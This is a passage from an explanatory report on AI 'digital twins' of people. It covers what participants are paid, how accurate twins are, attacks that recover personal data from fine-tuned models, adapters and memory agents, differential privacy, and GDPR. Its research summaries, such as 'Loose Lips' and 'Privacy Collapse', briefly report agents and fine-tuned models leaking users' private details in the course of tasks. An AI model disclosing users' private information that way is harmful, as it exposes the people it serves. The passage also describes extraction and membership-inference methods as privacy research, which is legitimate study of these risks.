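Even less information is available about Simile's participants. Some members of the Gallup Panel gave interviews for the partnership. Panel members normally earn points for surveys and can exchange the points for gift cards or charitable donations, according to Gallup's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Neither Simile nor Gallup appears to have disclosed what members received for the long interviews, whether they earn anything when a customer questions their twins, or whether they can have the twins deleted. It is also unclear what the 400,000 people in the CVS project agreed to.

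The university studies are much more open. Park and colleagues paid $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and $30 for a second round two weeks later, plus small bonuses from the games. That works out at roughly $24 an hour. Participants have 25 years to ask for their data to be removed. The researchers warned them that future models might infer more from the same interview. The consent covers only academic research, and Park and colleagues state that neither the interviews nor the twins will be used commercially. Simile therefore needs separate permission from the people its own product simulates.

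For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to complete four rounds of surveys, which took about 2.4 hours in total. They published the answers so that anyone could build twins from them. People have downloaded the data about 15,000 times, so a participant who changed her mind could not have every copy deleted.

Other companies that collect interviews or personal data offer very different terms. Conveo sells recordings of AI-led video interviews to several subscribers and pays once for each interview. Its *Research Participation Agreement* lets participants withdraw at any time, and the company will then take down their recordings within 30 days. Pulse Labs (2026) makes permission irrevocable and warns that data may be impossible to delete once it has gone into a client's results.

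Deleting an interview transcript would delete the twin made from it, but customers would still have the answers the twin had already given. Simile also used its interviews to design a shared model of human behaviour, and deleting one transcript might not change that model.

### One fee or a payment for each question

Participants could easily earn less from a payment for each question than from a single fee, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose a customer on Brox's cheapest plan asks all 60,000 twins a thousand questions a year. The customer pays $100 a question, or about 0.17 cents for each twin's answer. If Brox passed on half of this, a participant would earn 83 cents a year from that customer and would need 24 such customers to earn $20.

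A customer on the most expensive plan would bring her $12.50, so two of them would earn her more than a $20 fee. The better arrangement for her therefore depends on how many customers Brox has and what they pay, which Brox knows when it sets the fee but she doesn't.

Paying people for updates may be more realistic. EMARKETER points out that Brox's twins are snapshots, which can go out of date. If a woman loses her job after her interview, her twin will still spend as if she had a salary. If customers care about this, the company has to interview and pay her again. Verb's original monthly fee worked a little like this, since its users kept supplying new records.

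### How often a twin gives the right answer

Park and colleagues tested their twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, leaving out questions that overlapped with the interview. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also compared the twins' accuracy with how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

| Method of prediction | Answers that matched the participant's |
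|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of 92%, but giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% by the same measure. It is fairer to say that the best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between that crude guess and people's own consistency. This is still a substantial improvement, and the interview clearly gave the model information that age, race and politics did not.

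The twins were much worse at predicting behaviour. In the games for real money, they predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did, partly because they acted more like rational profit-seekers than the participants did. In the five experiments, they typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold.

Simile's head of product told the New York Times that its simulated responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and population. The article does not explain how accuracy was measured. If people repeat only about 80% of their own answers after two weeks, a twin is unlikely to get 99% of a person's answers right. The 99% may refer to group averages, which are easier to predict.

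Twins built from surveys also looked good at first. On questions that Toubia and colleagues had held back, their twins reached 72% accuracy, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. The same group then joined other researchers to run a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They registered their methods in advance, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a news article or apply for a particular job.

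The twins, which were given more than 500 of each person's earlier answers, scored 74.8%. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. Even random answers scored 62.9%, because Peng and colleagues measured how close each answer was to the person's own, rather than counting exact matches as Park and colleagues did. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83.3%.

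Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each outcome, to see whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. The average was only about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

### How a twin can score well without knowing the person

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose half of a group answers 3 and the other half answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that answers 4 for everyone is always one point off, so it scores 83.3% without any information about who gave which answer. A model that answers 3 or 5 at random also averages 83.3%, and its answers have the right spread. A model that answers 5 for everyone who said 3, and 3 for everyone who said 5, still scores 66.7%.

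Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this idea to four public datasets. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's difference from that average. The models' predictions explained between 2% and 11% of these differences. In all four datasets, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answer more accurately than the AI model did.

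People's differences from the average could be noise, which no twin could predict. Ahn and colleagues checked this using the Twin-2K-500 questions that participants had answered twice, and found that about 61% of the variation was stable. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as whether someone likes jazz or dislikes coriander. The twins recovered only about a tenth of that part, while the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so the twins missed a lot that could be known about them.

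Richer descriptions helped only a little. In the data from Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the share of differences between people that the model explained rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Newer models did no better, and fine-tuning on people's answers worsened predictions of question-specific differences. The share fell almost to zero when Ahn and colleagues gave each person's twin to somebody else, which shows that the twins contained some personal information, though not much.

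A company still has one good reason to use a twin. The average answer to a question about a new product is unknown until somebody asks real people. Before then, a model may give a useful first guess at that average, even if it can't tell one customer from another.

Twins in other studies have matched people more closely. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Their best results were an accuracy of 78.8%, on the measure of closeness Peng and colleagues used, and a correlation of 0.59. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for survey questions with ordered answers, before correcting for inconsistency.

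The choice of questions probably explains much of this disagreement. The German survey asks about work, family and household equipment, and a person's old answers on these subjects often determine the new ones. Ahn and colleagues found that the Twin-2K-500 twins did far better on people's support for government policies than on other questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a Dutch panel, where twins reproduced the spread of answers about family, politics and religion better than that of answers about leisure and personality. A twin might therefore predict a woman's politics quite well but be a poor guide to whether she would buy a new drink.

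### Are twins good enough for groups?

Most customers want to know about groups, so errors in individual twins may not matter if they cancel out. Jia and colleagues' results give this some support. A model with no personal information matched people's answers exactly about 48% of the time. Adding their survey histories raised this only to about 53%, but it brought the overall distribution of answers about 40% closer to the real one.

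However, the errors do not always cancel out. Peng and colleagues found in their studies that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which they compare to the error from asking about ten people. A panel of 60,000 twins would not fix the problem if the twins all tended to make the same mistake.

Direct tests against polls have given mixed results. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that they also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a more favourable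 test with 7,755 British participants, in which a synthetic audience from the company Electric Twin closely matched human panels on subjects such as grocery shopping and social media. The human panels also differed considerably from one another, which made matching them a less demanding test.

Gallup is running its own test of Simile's method. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, reports that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews from autumn 2025. Gallup then compared their twins' answers with those of real panel members. Marlar and Ritter write that the results for the general population were close enough to justify more research, particularly on subjects near those of the interviews, but they give no figures. Gallup still has to find out how quickly accuracy falls on less familiar subjects and as the twins get older. It will not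 use simulated answers in its published estimates, which suggests that it does not yet trust them to replace asking people.

### Why one participant has little bargaining power

If a customer wants an average, removing one twin from a panel of 60,000 changes a percentage by less than 0.002 points, so Brox would lose almost nothing if a participant refused to renew. The price of her data is already lower because it correlates with other people's. A weak twin lowers it further, because a buyer has little reason to pay for an interview that adds little to what a model can guess from her age, income and politics.

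Even where interviews help, a company may need only a short one. Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the shortened transcripts kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. A participant who offers a longer interview is therefore in a weak position to ask for more money.

Companies may also be able to avoid interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that businesses could build twins from the loyalty programmes and repeat surveys they already have. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that uses no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. On the kinds of opinion survey used to train it, the simulator correctly predicted which way groups differed 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than two models that ran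 on a provider's servers. It was less accurate than those models on new questions, but a cheap substitute still limits what companies will pay for interviews.

People who are hard to recruit should be able to ask for more money. EMARKETER mentions luxury brands that want to study very rich customers, whom ordinary panels struggle to reach. Losing one such person would noticeably weaken a panel that had only twelve. But Jia and colleagues found that twins were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers. The participants with the most bargaining power may therefore have some of the least accurate twins, and a careful buyer might prefer to pay them for a real interview.

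The experiments also suggest that a participant's future answers are worth more than her twin. Her earlier answer to a question predicts her later answer to it far better than a twin does, and only she can say what she thinks of something new. A company that needs to check its twins against real people has to keep paying some participants to answer.

### When a wrong answer affects a real person

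A twin can be too inaccurate to earn its owner much money and still harm her. Suppose a pharmacy used twins to identify the half of its patients who were most likely to skip their medicine. If the twins' predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with the patients' behaviour, and both were normally distributed, the pharmacy would put 44% of patients in the wrong half, compared with 50% if it chose by coin toss. At Kinzinger and Hartmann's best correlation, 0.59, it would still misplace about 30%.

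The New York Times describes CVS's twins as a way to research how patients behave in general, and does not report that CVS used them to make decisions about individuals. But a company with a twin of a particular customer might be tempted to use it that way. A score of 75% or 92% would make this look safer than it is, and the customer might never learn why she received a reminder, a higher price or a refusal.

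Errors about groups can also affect people who never gave an interview. If twins of Black adults wrongly show little interest in a new health service, a company may decide not to offer it in Black neighbourhoods. No individual could point to a false statement about herself, and removing one participant's twin would not correct the mistake.

A contract could reduce some of these risks by forbidding customers to use a twin in decisions about the person it copies, and by letting participants see and correct its answers. Conveo already limits its subscribers to internal research and bars them from trying to find the people in its recordings. Brox and Simile may have similar rules, but participants and the public need to see the terms to judge how much protection they give.

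## Experiments on recovering personal data from fine-tuned models

A contract that limits what customers do with a twin does not change what they could learn from the model itself. A diarist who sells an adapter instead of her diary may expect the diary to stay private. Researchers have tested this expectation by trying to recover three kinds of information from models.

The most obvious personal data to recover from a fine-tuned model is a person's own words. Through verbatim memorisation, a model can output a passage, or a detail such as a phone number, exactly as it appeared in the training data. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in that data, but this can be harmful. If a clinic trains a model on letters from its addiction patients, anyone who shows that a man's letter was among them learns that he was a patient. Trait inference recovers facts that the data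 may never state. For example, a personalised model that turns down every lunch invitation during Ramadan reveals its owner's religion, even if she never wrote about it.

Personal data should be easiest to recover from models fine-tuned on small, distinctive datasets. A model can predict "I went to the shops" from its general knowledge of English, but it can predict a phone number or an odd family nickname only by storing it. Each record also makes up a larger share of a small dataset, and developers usually train on the data several times. A diary is small and distinctive, and it repeats the same names. Experiments support most, but not all, of this reasoning.

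### How often attacks succeed

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could leak names and phone numbers from its training data, as *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) recounts. In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested fine-tuned models by comparing them with the public models they started from. If the fine-tuned model predicts a text much better than the public model does, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data.

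In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) extended this comparison to adapters. They trained adapters for three models on sets of news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 items each. They tried fifteen attacks on 512 items from the training data and 512 that the models had not seen. They measured AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training item higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. After three passes over the data, the best attacks on Llama-2-7B reached 0.765 for the news, 0.721 for the conversations and 0.775 for the exam questions. After ten passes, AUC approached 1.0.

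Comparing the adapted model with its base model raised the score for exam questions from 0.689 to 0.775. A seller cannot prevent this comparison, because anyone who uses the adapter also has the base model. An earlier study that tried only one attack had concluded that adapters were safe.

*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that measures such as AUC are poor indicators of real risk. Ran and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, but if the scores for training records and unseen records follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.775 means that an attack that wrongly flags 1% of unseen records catches about 10% of training records. If an attacker checked 1,000 people's records, of which 10 were in the training data, the attack would correctly identify about one person and wrongly flag about ten. It would be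 poor evidence that any particular person's record was in the training data, although it could be very good evidence after ten training passes over the data.

Large general models are harder to attack because each text is a tiny part of their training. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained models of up to a billion weights on web text and tested one of the strongest known attacks on them. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

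Some earlier tests reported much better results because they compared texts from different periods. Researchers often did not know what a company had trained its model on, so they treated texts from before the model's cut-off date as training data and later texts as unseen. A program could tell the two groups apart by their dates and topics without using the model. Ran and colleagues note that on fair comparisons, such attacks did little better than chance. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for this bias. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead matches the two groups by date, quality and vocabulary, and measures how many training texts an attack finds when it wrongly flags 5% of the unseen texts.

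In a dispute over royalties, a contributor who suspects that a company trained a model on her work might compare the model's behaviour on that work with its behaviour on her unpublished drafts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences between two such sets cause many false positives. A dishonest contributor could therefore choose unusual drafts to support a claim against a company that had never used her work.

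### Names in hospital records

Attempts to extract exact names have often done poorly. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. The 26,306 summaries contained people's names, but the plans did not. In the test, the attacker had parts of the records without the names and tried to make the model supply the names.

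After training on the records, Llama 3.2 1B gave one correct name, the same number as before. Gemma 3 12B gave 40 correct names after training but 51 before, presumably because a large model sometimes guesses a common name correctly. Without this comparison, the 40 names would have looked like evidence of memorisation. When the attacker also knew the first letter of the name, Llama 3.2 1B gave 91 correct answers after training, up from 25, though both totals covered only 15 different names.

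Repetition mattered less than expected. A name's frequency in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were very common, but the model memorised them only when Szep and colleagues raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suspect that a detail's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. The models also leaked less from a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, so small datasets are not always the most exposed. Making the adapter eight times larger increased the number of different names extracted, but not the total.

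A correct answer can also come from a clue in the question. Anyone who knows a woman's name and employer may be able to guess her work email address. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that such clues have inflated estimates of memorisation. A correct guess about the diarist may harm her as much as a memorised fact, but withholding her diary would not have prevented the guess.

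### What weights reveal that answers may not

A buyer who has the model's weights can run as many tests as they like without anyone noticing. Most of Ran and colleagues' attacks also need values from inside the model, such as its exact error on a given text. They note that OpenAI's and Hugging Face's online services do not return enough information for these attacks, though attacks that use only the model's answers may still work.

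The buyer can also try to recover data by training the model further. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught small models the email addresses of people in the archive of the energy company Enron, then trained them on encyclopaedia articles until they gave fewer correct addresses. After more training on text that the models had generated, recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, it rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had once learned the addresses, but did not rise in a matching model that had never seen them. The attack was much weaker when names were paired with answers at random, so it may rely partly on the regular form of email addresses.

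Traces of the training data can also remain in a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that an AI agent could use these traces to identify what a model had been fine-tuned for. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovered more detail with less access, using only the probabilities that models gave to possible next words. It recovered facts word for word that researchers had planted in the fine-tuning data, as well as an invented person accidentally added by the software that wrote the training texts.

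Hosted access therefore helps protect the diarist from customers, particularly if the host returns only text, limits the number of questions and watches for suspicious patterns. It does not protect her from the host, who holds everything. Customers can still learn about her from the twin's answers, which must reveal something about her to be useful.

Secure hardware, such as the sealed chips that Vana uses, reduces the need to trust the host. It does not prevent trait inference, because the answers still leave the hardware. Cryptographic methods have a similar weakness if they reveal intermediate results. *VeilTune* (2026) examined protocols that let one company train an adapter with another's data, supposedly without sharing either. The data's owner could use values revealed during training to copy the adapter. On the hardest of four tasks, the copy gave the same answer as the original 82.9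 to 93.0% of the time, compared with at most 72.4% for a model made without those values. The protocols' security proofs were still correct, because they allowed those values to be revealed.

### Agents that remember

Attackers can also learn about a person from an agent that has a memory of her. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested what an outsider could learn by giving such an agent ordinary tasks. For example, a coworker might ask a woman's agent to pick a restaurant, and later to order food for a meeting. If it chooses vegetarian food unprompted both times, the coworker can infer that she is probably a vegetarian without asking about her or seeing her records.

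The attack scored more than six times as high as the best of seven earlier attacks across four sets of tests, and it also worked on three commercial memory services. This comparison does not show that most of its guesses were right. Filtering the agent's replies left much of the information recoverable. Stronger controls worked better but made the agent less useful, because it can't choose food that suits a user without revealing their tastes or dietary needs.

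*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary text could reveal a memory it never mentioned. The test used 15 memories from a single profile, so it shows that such leaks are possible but not how common they are. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested agents talking to one another and found that they leaked more when they prioritised finishing the task and when the conversation was longer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, leaked more than others.

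A seller can also pack a personality into a file of instructions that any compatible agent can load. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such files from the conversations of 50 simulated users. A buyer who opens the file can read a summary of facts that were scattered over many conversations. A customer who can only question the agent can still learn the person's background and way of speaking. Removing personal details hid some habits of speech but left much about the person's background and personality exposed.

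One encouraging result comes from *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), which simulated a user with 24 personal attributes talking to a support agent over many sessions. When the agent used its memory, its replies improved, but the conversations revealed more about the user, partly because the user confirmed the agent's guesses. Telling the agent not to state or assume personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in replies. Filtering or anonymising the text lost much more of that improvement.

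Such an instruction may stop working if the model is sold and the buyer fine-tunes it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could make a model disclose private information from its memory inappropriately. In one example, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 included private details in a reply where the original model had left them out. The memory included a divorce, therapy sessions and a suspended professional licence. A buyer who fine-tunes a companion like CarynAI to be more entertaining could therefore unintentionally expose its users' confessions.

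### A mathematical limit on exposure

None of these tests can rule out a better attack next year. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. It compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A training procedure A meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, any output is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. The same limit applies to whatever people later do with the output. If a woman would have a 2% chance of being refused insurance without her data in the dataset, including it can raise that chance to at most 5.4%. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 2.2%.

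The guarantee covers only the effect of her own data, so differential privacy does not remove data externalities.

To meet the standard, a developer limits how much any one record can change the weights at each training step, then adds random noise. Ran and colleagues compared this with a cheaper defence that leaves out the layers of the adapter that leak most. For Llama-2, the results were:

| Training data | Best attack, no defence | Leaky layers left out | Noise, ε = 10 | Rise in prediction error from noise | Training time with noise |
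|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.765 | 0.620 | 0.539 | 11% | 31 times |
| Conversations | 0.721 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 4% | 7 times |
| Exam questions | 0.775 | 0.654 | 0.527 | 15% | 11 times |

With noise, every attack did little better than guessing, even though an ε of 10 allows an output to be about 22,000 times as likely with a record as without it. The guarantee therefore permits much more successful attacks than those known, and somebody may find one. Ran and colleagues consider the method's drawbacks too great for practical use. They had better results from randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training, which lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality but offers no such guarantee.

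Szep and colleagues found that noisy training cut one measure of leakage from the hospital summaries by more than 60%, more than any other defence they tried, but its results varied a lot between runs. Training the finished model to withhold names was more reliable overall. Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, reports that a more selective form of noisy fine-tuning balances privacy and usefulness better, but describes the remaining loss of quality in existing methods as substantial.

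### Why a twin cannot hide its owner

Privacy guarantees for individual records may do little to protect a person with many records. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) states that a guarantee of ε for each record weakens to kε for a person with k records. If ε is 1, one email can change the probability of any model output by a factor of at most 2.7, but for a person with ten emails that limit rises to about 22,000. A diary with thousands of entries, each treated as a separate record, would have no meaningful protection.

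An attacker may also care more about the person than about any single record. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes how someone with a few of a woman's emails could try to tell whether a company had trained a model on her mailbox, even if the training data did not include those particular emails.

A developer can protect whole people by treating everything each person contributed as one unit, but this generally requires more noise or less data from each of them. This can work for a model trained on a million people, which does not depend on any one of them, but a twin depends on its owner's data. Suppose a model would name the diarist's home town correctly 1% of the time without her diary. At an ε of 1, it could do so at most 2.7% of the time with the diary. A twin that answered correctly 90% of the time would need an ε of at least 4.5 for that one fact. To be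 as accurate on a hundred such facts independently, it would need an ε of about 450, which is too high for the guarantee to provide any meaningful protection.

A partial solution is to protect only what people share. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) uses a design in which a server publishes noisy information drawn from everyone's data, and each user combines it with her own data to make a personal model. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) studies a similar design, in which the final personalisation step can have no privacy protection at all. The other contributors remain protected whatever the user does with her model, but she is protected only as long as she keeps it to herself. The design therefore suits an assistant on her phone much better than a digital twin she wants to sell.

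### Making a model forget

If a contributor changes her mind, a company can try machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five methods on a model that had learned the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people. After one method, the model typically produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But researchers who could see its internal probabilities recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes, because the method had made the correct characters so unlikely that they stood out.

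*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) found that someone who sees only a model's text answers can recover the questions it has learned to refuse. If one of those questions was about a woman's criminal record, her deletion request has drawn attention to the record. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models can also regain forgotten content after further training on harmless data, which a buyer might do for ordinary reasons.

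Some unlearning methods have worked in some tests. Negative preference optimisation made the attack that recovered Enron addresses much weaker. Szep and colleagues also found that UnDial reduced leakage fairly consistently. But these results apply to particular attacks, and a company that reports a successful deletion may have tested only whether the model still answers direct questions.

The dependable way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a large general model each time somebody objects is hardly possible, but retraining one person's adapter is practical. Geyko and colleagues trained one on a phone in less than two hours. The diarist could delete an entry, train a new adapter and have the host replace the old one the same day. A buyer who already has the old adapter would have to delete it too, and even with a model deletion order, a court or regulator can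 act only on the copies it can find.

### Paying for the loss of privacy

Useful data always reduces somebody's privacy, so a buyer could pay for that loss rather than for the data's usefulness, as in Data Shapley. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth proposed that people should sell privacy loss, measured by ε. In their model, a hospital knows whether each patient has some condition, and an analyst wants to estimate how many do. Patients cannot lie about the condition, but they can lie about how much they mind its use. Each patient's cost rises with the ε the analyst uses.

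Suppose the analyst needs data from three of five patients at a given ε, and the patients' costs are $1, $2, $3, $4 and $10. The auction accepts the three lowest bids and pays each of those patients $4, the lowest rejected bid. The patient whose cost is $2 gains nothing by asking for $3.50, since she would still receive $4, and if she asked for $5 she would lose the sale. Ghosh and Roth show that this kind of auction is the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy among schemes in which no seller would prefer another's deal. They also design an auction for an analyst with a fixed budget.

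A bid can itself reveal private information. If a patient visits a cancer specialist and then asks for much more money for their data, people may guess that the patient has cancer. Ghosh and Roth prove that when prices may depend on the data in unknown ways, no auction of this kind can compensate everyone for this extra loss of privacy and still produce a useful estimate. Patients with the condition may also ask for the most, so an analyst who buys only from the cheapest sellers could get a misleading sample.

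Later designs require more information from sellers. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) describes an auction in which sellers state both their price and how much privacy they will give up, so the rules must make it in their interest to report both honestly. Like the hospital auction, it assumes that people know what their privacy is worth to them, but in the gift-card experiment, people's answers depended heavily on which card they were holding.

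Bo and Chang (2025), in *Privacy Data Pricing*, set prices for a platform that sells noisy answers about a database. Each person receives:

payment = c × s / √(σ/2)

Here s is the most that her record could change the answer, σ is the variance of the noise, and c is the value placed on her privacy. The fraction s / √(σ/2) is an upper limit on her ε, so her payment is proportional to the most privacy she could lose. Quadrupling the variance halves her payment, and she receives nothing for a question that does not involve her record. The prices are also arbitrage-free, meaning that a buyer cannot save money by combining cheaper answers.

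A sale happens only if the answer is worth enough to the buyer to cover the payments to everyone in the database. Suppose those payments total $100. If the answer is worth $80 to the buyer, there is no sale. If it is worth $150, the buyer pays $100, which all goes to the contributors. If it is worth $250, the platform charges half of that, $125, keeps $25 and passes on the same $100. If c matches what the contributors lose, the payment leaves them no better off than if they had refused, while the buyer gains $125.

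These prices suit statistics about many people, where each person's ε can be small. Ghosh and Roth consider only values below 1. A twin that encoded a hundred facts about the diarist would need an ε of about 450. At $1 per unit, she would receive about $450, several times what Brox reportedly pays for its interviews. But there is little reason to think her loss keeps growing in proportion to ε. Once a buyer can predict most of what she would say, a further increase may add almost nothing to her loss.

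## European data protection law: can a person sell the use of their data?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, a person may take money for the use of their data but cannot sell the right to withdraw permission. Suppose a firm in the EU pays Ada €50 for a year of her private messages, trains a model on them and sells the model to another company. If Ada changes her mind six months later, she can still withdraw permission, but how much of her data she can take back depends mainly on what kind of model the firm made.

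### What the €50 buys

The GDPR does not give people ownership of their personal data. It regulates "processing", which includes collecting, storing, training on and selling data. A controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, needs at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6.

The obvious legal ground is Ada's consent. It must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the firm must be able to prove that she gave it. If she agreed to "research to improve our services", her consent would probably not cover selling a model that imitates her. Under Article 7, she can withdraw her consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, and an irrevocable sale clause like Kled's cannot remove this right. Ada could still license the copyright in her messages permanently, but the firm would also need a legal ground under the GDPR.

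The firm might prefer to argue that it needs the messages to carry out its contract with her, rather than rely on consent, which she could withdraw. Regulators interpret this argument narrowly, since otherwise any company could avoid the rules on consent by writing the use it wanted into a contract. The firm could also claim a "legitimate interest" in training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, sets out the conditions for this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

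The GDPR does not directly settle whether Ada must return the €50. But her consent is not freely given if she would suffer for withdrawing it. If the licence was for a year and she leaves after six months, the firm might be allowed to demand €25 back, because it would only be recovering payment for the months it lost. A €500 penalty would almost certainly not be acceptable.

### Messages that other people wrote

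Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects. A firm cannot use such data on the basis of legitimate interest alone. It needs explicit consent or another exception, for example that the person has clearly made the information public.

Ada can give explicit consent to the use of her own medical history, but not her friend Ben's. If Ben wrote to her that he had started taking antidepressants, the firm would need his explicit consent to use that message. For his messages about football, it might rely on a legitimate interest, but Ben could argue that he never expected a company to read them. The EDPB tells regulators to consider such expectations, which depend partly on whether the person has any relationship with the company.

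In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice considered data sets that mix sensitive and ordinary items which a company cannot separate when it collects them. The EDPB explains that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception covers it. A year of private messages will almost certainly contain a sensitive item, so the firm would have to filter the messages before collecting them or get consent from everyone concerned. Either could easily cost more than €50.

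The firm must generally also tell Ben that it has his data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Ada may have duties too, because the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities, such as keeping a friend's messages on a phone, probably doesn't cover selling those messages to a company. Claru's terms make the uploader responsible for everyone else's consent, but they would not take away Ben's rights against the company.

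### When the firm sells the model

Buying a model can also mean buying personal data. The European Data Protection Board distinguishes models designed to reproduce information about particular people from models that were only trained on such information.

A model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate her is never anonymous, and neither is a model designed to answer questions about her from its training data. A digital twin of Ada would therefore count as personal data even if the buyer received only an adapter and none of her messages.

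A general model trained on thousands of people's messages might be anonymous, but the firm would have to show that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from the model, or of getting it from an answer, was insignificant. Regulators must consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. They must consider people who have the model's weights as well as people who can only send it questions. A model that only a few employees could use might therefore pass the test, but fail it if the firm published the model.

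This test is demanding, because the attacks on adapters that worked better than guessing would count against a firm. Passing such tests would only be evidence of resistance to those attacks, so regulators should also look at how the firm chose and filtered its data, and whether it used protections such as differential privacy. If the firm cannot document its claim, a regulator may find that it has broken the GDPR's accountability rule, even if the regulator has not extracted any messages.

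The buyer has to make its own checks. If the model contains personal data, the company that uses it is also a controller and needs its own legal ground. Ada's consent to the first firm does not automatically cover a buyer she has never heard of. The buyer should find out where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found the training unlawful. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough these checks should be. A seller's declaration that its system complies with EU law can help, but it is not conclusive.

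### What Ada can get back

When Ada withdraws her consent, the firm's earlier use of her messages remains lawful, but it needs another legal ground to do anything with them after that. If it has none, Article 17 requires it to erase them. Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it gave the messages to that it has erased them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Taken together, these rules probably lead to the following results:

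| What the firm or buyer holds | What Ada can demand after withdrawing consent |
|---|---|
| Her message files | Erasure, unless another legal ground applies |
| A twin that searches her messages | Erasure of the messages, which leaves the twin with nothing to search |
| An adapter that imitates her | Erasure of the adapter, because it is personal data |
| A large model that can still reveal her data | Some remedy, such as retraining or removing the data, depending on the case |
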